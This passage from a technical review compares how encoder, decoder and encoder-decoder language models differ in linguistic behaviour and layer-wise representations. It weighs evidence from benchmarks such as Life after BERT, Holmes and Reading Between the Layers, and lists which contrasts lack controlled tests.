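*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested the behaviour of 29 models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 but not DeBERTa. A typical task is to choose between *younger* and *older* in *A 41 year old is (mask) than a 42 year old*. The study concluded that architecture, direction of attention, objective and amount of data don't predict a model's linguistic abilities. RoBERTa-large was usually among the best models despite its similarity to BERT-large. Its larger training set doesn't seem to fully explain this, because BART-large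 trained on the same data and did worse. T5-large and BART-large had very different results, although both are encoder-decoders.

This is weak evidence that architecture has no effect. In the tests of different model sizes, every model scored near chance on three of the six tasks, so those tasks couldn't reveal differences between families. Scores also depended on how the question was worded. On one negation task, the smallest GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 59.6% across five phrasings.

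For the *Holmes* benchmark, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) tested representations instead, training linear probes on the last layer of 59 models with 208 datasets on topics from word structure to discourse. They found that architecture matters a great deal, especially for word structure and syntax. Decoders did worse than encoders, and even decoders with 70 billion parameters represented words less consistently than encoders with 110 million.

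Lialin and colleagues and Waldis and colleagues can both be right, because a model may do well at choosing words even if a linear probe finds little in its last layer. Probing only the last layer also puts decoders at a disadvantage, since it is an especially poor layer for probing them. The Holmes result is therefore better evidence about the last layer than about linguistic competence, the term Waldis and colleagues use for what it measures. Probing every layer of the same models would show how much of the gap remains.

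In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) examined every layer of 25 models, including members of all five families. They report that the best layer depends on architecture and objective. Masked encoders tend to do best in their later middle layers, while encoder-decoders do best in early layers on classification and in later layers on multiple-choice questions.

However, the best layer also depended on how Batra and colleagues turned a text into a single vector. It fell in the first third of the model in 61% of runs when they averaged all the token vectors, and in the last third in 67% when they used the classification token. For encoders trained to produce sentence vectors, this choice alone moved the best layer from the last to an early one. They tested GPT-2 and the other decoders only on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't allow a comparison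 with BERT on classification or sentence similarity.

### Which differences have survived a controlled comparison

The difference in behaviour between encoders and decoders has survived in the Ettin pairs, as a joint effect of attention and objective.

Two internal differences have held up at least in part. The first is that causal models, unlike masked models, learn position without position vectors, which Haviv and colleagues showed with text from a single collection. The causal mask is probably a large part of the reason. The second is how a token's representation changes from layer to layer. The training objective had its own effect on these changes, though this was shown only in Voita and colleagues' six-layer models.

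Some evidence suggests that replaced-token detection helps models encode syntax. ELECTRA, which is trained with this objective, keeps more syntax in its top layers than BERT does, and a similar objective improved results on syntax probes in Alajrami and Aletras's experiment. Neither result includes a range across random seeds.

Most of the other contrasts still lack a matched test:

- attention sinks on the first token in GPT-2 and on separators in BERT
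- GPT-2's higher average cosine similarity
- the number of neurons involved in subject-verb agreement
- the tokens and layers where BERT and GPT-2 retrieve facts
- DeBERTa-v3's loss of word identity in its last layers

There is no controlled comparison of internal measures for T5. Such a comparison would need an encoder-decoder trained on the same data as a matched encoder and decoder, and Ettin doesn't include an encoder-decoder.
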